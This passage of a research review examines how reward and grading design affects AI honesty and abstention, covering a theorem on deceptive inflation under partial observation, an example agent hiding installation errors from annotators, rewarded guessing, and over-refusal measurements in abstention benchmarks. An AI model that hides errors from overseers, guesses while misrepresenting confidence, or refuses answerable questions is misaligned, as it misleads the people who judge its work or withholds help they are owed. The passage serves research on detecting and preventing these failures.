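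Lang and colleagues prove that one of these two problems must occur whenever the behaviour that looks best to annotators differs from the behaviour that is actually best, provided that the same run always looks the same to the annotator. Compared with the best agent, the trained agent either makes annotators overestimate it more (deceptive inflation) or performs worse while making annotators underestimate it less (overjustification). DPO has the same problem because it learns from the same judgements.

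The theorem is a mathematical result, and the installation example is a small simulation with an artificial annotator. For evidence from trained language models, Lang and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, in which models developed deceptive behaviour from feedback by people who saw only part of the work or had little time to judge it.

### What a "could not see" label would repair

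Even if annotators could report that a silent log doesn't show what happened with CUDA, deleting those judgements would not remove the incentive to hide errors. The reward model would still give silent logs a score, extrapolated from other logs, and hiding an error would increase the reward whenever that score is higher than −4, the value of a visible failure.

The developer can't solve this by giving every silent log a fixed low score either. A score of −5 would stop the agent from hiding errors in the first case, but in the second it would make honest stopping look worse than the doomed installation. No plausible score for silent logs would fix the second case. A hidden attempt leaves the same log as stopping if it fails and a much better one if it succeeds, so it always looks better than stopping.

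The label helps if someone then inspects the computer, as a pharmacist might review the 400 uncheckable items in the earlier example of 1,000 comparisons. After an inspection, the developer can score a hidden failure at −5 and an honest stop at 1. Inspecting everything would be expensive, so Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few judgements based on full information with many cheap ones based on partial information.

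Even then, annotators can report missing evidence only if they realise that it is missing. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so an annotator who sees a success has no reason to report missing evidence. An annotator who confidently assumes that no message means no problem won't report it either.

Another approach is to correct for what annotators believe. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed, giving the reward model the artificial annotator's exact beliefs. The agent learned the best behaviour in three cases but still hid errors in the one with 50% success and h = 0.5. The comparisons determine only the average value of successes with and without suppressed errors, so a reward model can fit them perfectly while rewarding suppression far too much. The researchers attribute one of the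 three good results to luck, because the comparisons left similar room for error there.

Real annotators' beliefs are unknown and differ from person to person. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values, provided that the comparisons would determine those values if the beliefs were known exactly. A "could not see" label would help estimate these beliefs by identifying the logs that annotators found ambiguous, but it would not show whether an annotator's suspicion was nearer to 10% or 90%, which the right correction depends on.

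### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Like annotators, language models can guess or abstain when they lack an answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual grading rewards guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being correct therefore earns p points on average, so even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

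They propose a penalty for errors that depends on a stated confidence threshold t:

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only if p, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than the threshold t. "I don't know" always scores 0, so a model should abstain when p is below t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

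| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 | −7.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

The threshold serves the same purpose as the one in Shah and Zhou's payment scheme for annotators. Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the threshold, because otherwise a model that often abstains and one that usually guesses could each be best under a different unstated penalty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. They would rather change these benchmarks than add special tests for false answers, since developers who compete on the main benchmarks would still gain by training models to guess.

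Better grading would not remove every false answer. Kalai and colleagues also show that a model trained only to imitate text will make errors even if the text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to invent at least 20% of birthdays. Grading affects whether later training teaches the model to admit that it doesn't know.

### The same models trained with two rewards

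The argument about grading is arithmetic, so it doesn't show how strongly a real model responds. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *TruthRL* by training the same language models to answer factual questions with two different rewards. The binary reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The three-valued reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

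Their algorithm samples several answers to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Suppose a model gives one right answer, two wrong answers and one "I don't know". The binary reward gives the abstention −1, below the average of −0.5, so training discourages it as much as a wrong answer. The three-valued reward gives it 0, above the average of −0.25, so training encourages it slightly. This reward encourages abstention whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, which matches Kalai and colleagues' threshold of 50%.

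These are the average results on four sets of questions, with documents from a search available to the model:

| Model | Training reward | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| | Binary | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| | Three-valued | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | None | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
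| | Binary | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| | Three-valued | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

The binary reward almost eliminated abstention. For every 100 questions, the Llama model trained with the three-valued reward gave about 29 fewer wrong answers and 8 fewer right ones than the one trained with the binary reward. The extra abstentions therefore replaced answers that were right about a fifth of the time, well below the 50% at which answering becomes worthwhile under the three-valued reward.

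Which reward is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If it does none, the binary reward gives the better model, with 52 right answers instead of 44. The three-valued reward is better once the harm of a wrong answer exceeds about 0.27 times the benefit of a right one, and the threshold for Qwen is similar. The binary reward might suit a quiz player, but someone asking about drug interactions should prefer the model trained with the three-valued reward.

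This is strong evidence that a third value can change behaviour, but here the value describes the model's own answer to a question with a known solution, not an annotator's comparison of two responses. The DPO experiments with tied pairs are more relevant to preference labels. In those experiments, models trained with a tie option mainly stayed closer to the starting model. A full test would train one chatbot on forced choices and another on the same comparisons with ties, conflicts and abstentions recorded, then compare their answers.

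### Labels for each step

A developer can also give more detailed feedback without adding any label values. *HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) did this for models that answer questions about images. The model first describes the image, then decides whether the description supports a confident conclusion, and then responds. *HumblePRM* trained two reward models on the same 3,000 examples, one with a correct-or-incorrect label on each of the three steps and the other with a label on the response alone.

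Two of these examples fail at different steps but get the same label. In one, the model wrongly describes a baseball team's uniforms as too blurry to read, then declines to name the team, which is the right decision given that description. In the other, it correctly describes a smashed shop window with a sign reading "Forced Entry", but then wrongly decides to explain how to break the glass, assuming that the user repairs it. The final response is wrong in both, so a reward model trained only on that label can't learn which step failed.

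The researchers then used each reward model to train two image models. On ambiguous images, a response counted as correct only if the model declined and gave the ambiguity as its reason.

| Model | Reward | Correct on clear images | Correct on ambiguous images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion parameters | None | 47.42% | 48.66% |
| | Response only | 54.67% | 48.34% |
| | Every step | 54.08% | 61.55% |
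| Gemma 4 E4B | None | 60.08% | 58.97% |
| | Response only | 62.58% | 55.42% |
| | Every step | 63.17% | 63.59% |

Both kinds of reward improved accuracy on clear images by similar amounts. On ambiguous images, rewards for every step improved abstention in both models, while rewards for the response alone didn't help and made Gemma slightly worse.

A model could score high on ambiguous images by declining everything, so Reddy and colleagues checked how often each model abstained on clear, safe images. Qwen abstained on 4.8% of them when rewarded for every step and 11.7% when rewarded for the response only. Gemma abstained on 1.8% and 1.3%, so its better abstention came with slightly more unnecessary caution.

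The exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking of the methods. In this second check, which gave an AI judge different scoring instructions, the untrained Gemma's abstention rate on ambiguous images was 12% instead of 59%. The judge, GPT-5.4, had also helped choose those images, and no people checked its verdicts. Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat the training to see how much the results vary by chance. Still, step-level rewards did best on ambiguous images for both models and under both sets of instructions.

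### Training on missing and conflicting evidence

The "ambiguous" category in *HumblePRM* covers images that support two incompatible readings as well as images too dark or blurry to support any. Shan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *EviBench*, separate these situations. Their benchmark has 3,182 questions about products in online shopping broadcasts, where the evidence may include photographs, video, speech and written details. The researchers removed some sources and edited others to contradict the rest. A model must choose a response, decide whether to abstain, cite its sources and classify the evidence:

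| State of the evidence | Example | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and sufficient | All sources show a jacket with long sleeves | Answer |
| Incomplete but sufficient | The video is missing, but a photograph shows the sleeves | Answer |
| Insufficient | No remaining source shows the sleeves | Abstain |
| In conflict | The size chart gives 52 cm and the product details give 55 cm | Abstain |

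The second row matters because there can be evidence for an answer even when a source is missing. A model that abstains whenever something is missing will refuse many questions it could have answered.

Models can choose good responses without recognising these states. Of the ten models tested without special training, GPT-5.5 chose the correct response most often, at 86.83%, but it classified the evidence correctly only 38.50% of the time. A binary score for the chosen response would not have shown this weakness.

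Shan and colleagues then trained four open models. After ordinary fine-tuning on correct examples, they trained each model on pairs of inputs with the same question but different evidence. In some pairs the change in evidence left the correct answer the same, and in others it meant the model should abstain. The model received a bonus for each part of its output, such as the classification or the decision to abstain, that was correct for both inputs.

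| Model | Abstained when required: untrained | Fine-tuned | Paired training | Refused when answerable: untrained | Fine-tuned | Paired training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 15.9% | 53.0% | 59.1% | 26.2% | 22.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 22.6% | 83.2% | 89.1% | 27.2% | 13.4% | 11.2% |
| TLive-Omni-4B | 47.3% | 92.2% | 98.8% | 23.0% | 29.1% | 27.3% |
| TLive-Omni-9B | 55.7% | 86.4% | 94.6% | 32.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% |

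Paired training improved required abstention in all four models without raising unnecessary refusals above their level after fine-tuning. But compared with before any training, TLive-Omni-4B still refused about 109 more answerable questions on this benchmark, while correctly abstaining on about 344 more. Other training methods also increased both correct abstentions and unnecessary refusals. On TLive-Omni-9B, for example, DPO raised required abstention from 86.4% to 92.5% and unnecessary refusals from 26.0% to 27.7%.

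A follow-up experiment compares detailed and all-or-nothing feedback on the same models. With detailed feedback, a model received a bonus for each correct part; with all-or-nothing feedback, it received a bonus only if its complete outputs for both inputs were correct. Under all-or-nothing feedback, the rate at which Qwen2.5-Omni-7B abstained when it should have fell from 59.1% to 53.9%, and its unnecessary refusals rose from 15.6% to 22.5%, so nearly all the benefit of paired training disappeared. The other three models also abstained less often when they should have.

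A likely reason is that the model gets the all-or-nothing bonus too rarely to learn much from it. Each output has six scored parts, so a pair has twelve. If a model gets each part right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it earns the bonus for only 28% of pairs.

The experiment is evidence that detailed feedback helps, but it doesn't isolate the value of separating conflicting evidence from insufficient evidence. The model has to abstain in both cases, and Shan and colleagues did not train a version that merged them. The distinction would matter more for a model that could ask for help, because it would ask the seller which measurement is right when the evidence conflicts and ask to see the sleeves when the evidence is insufficient.
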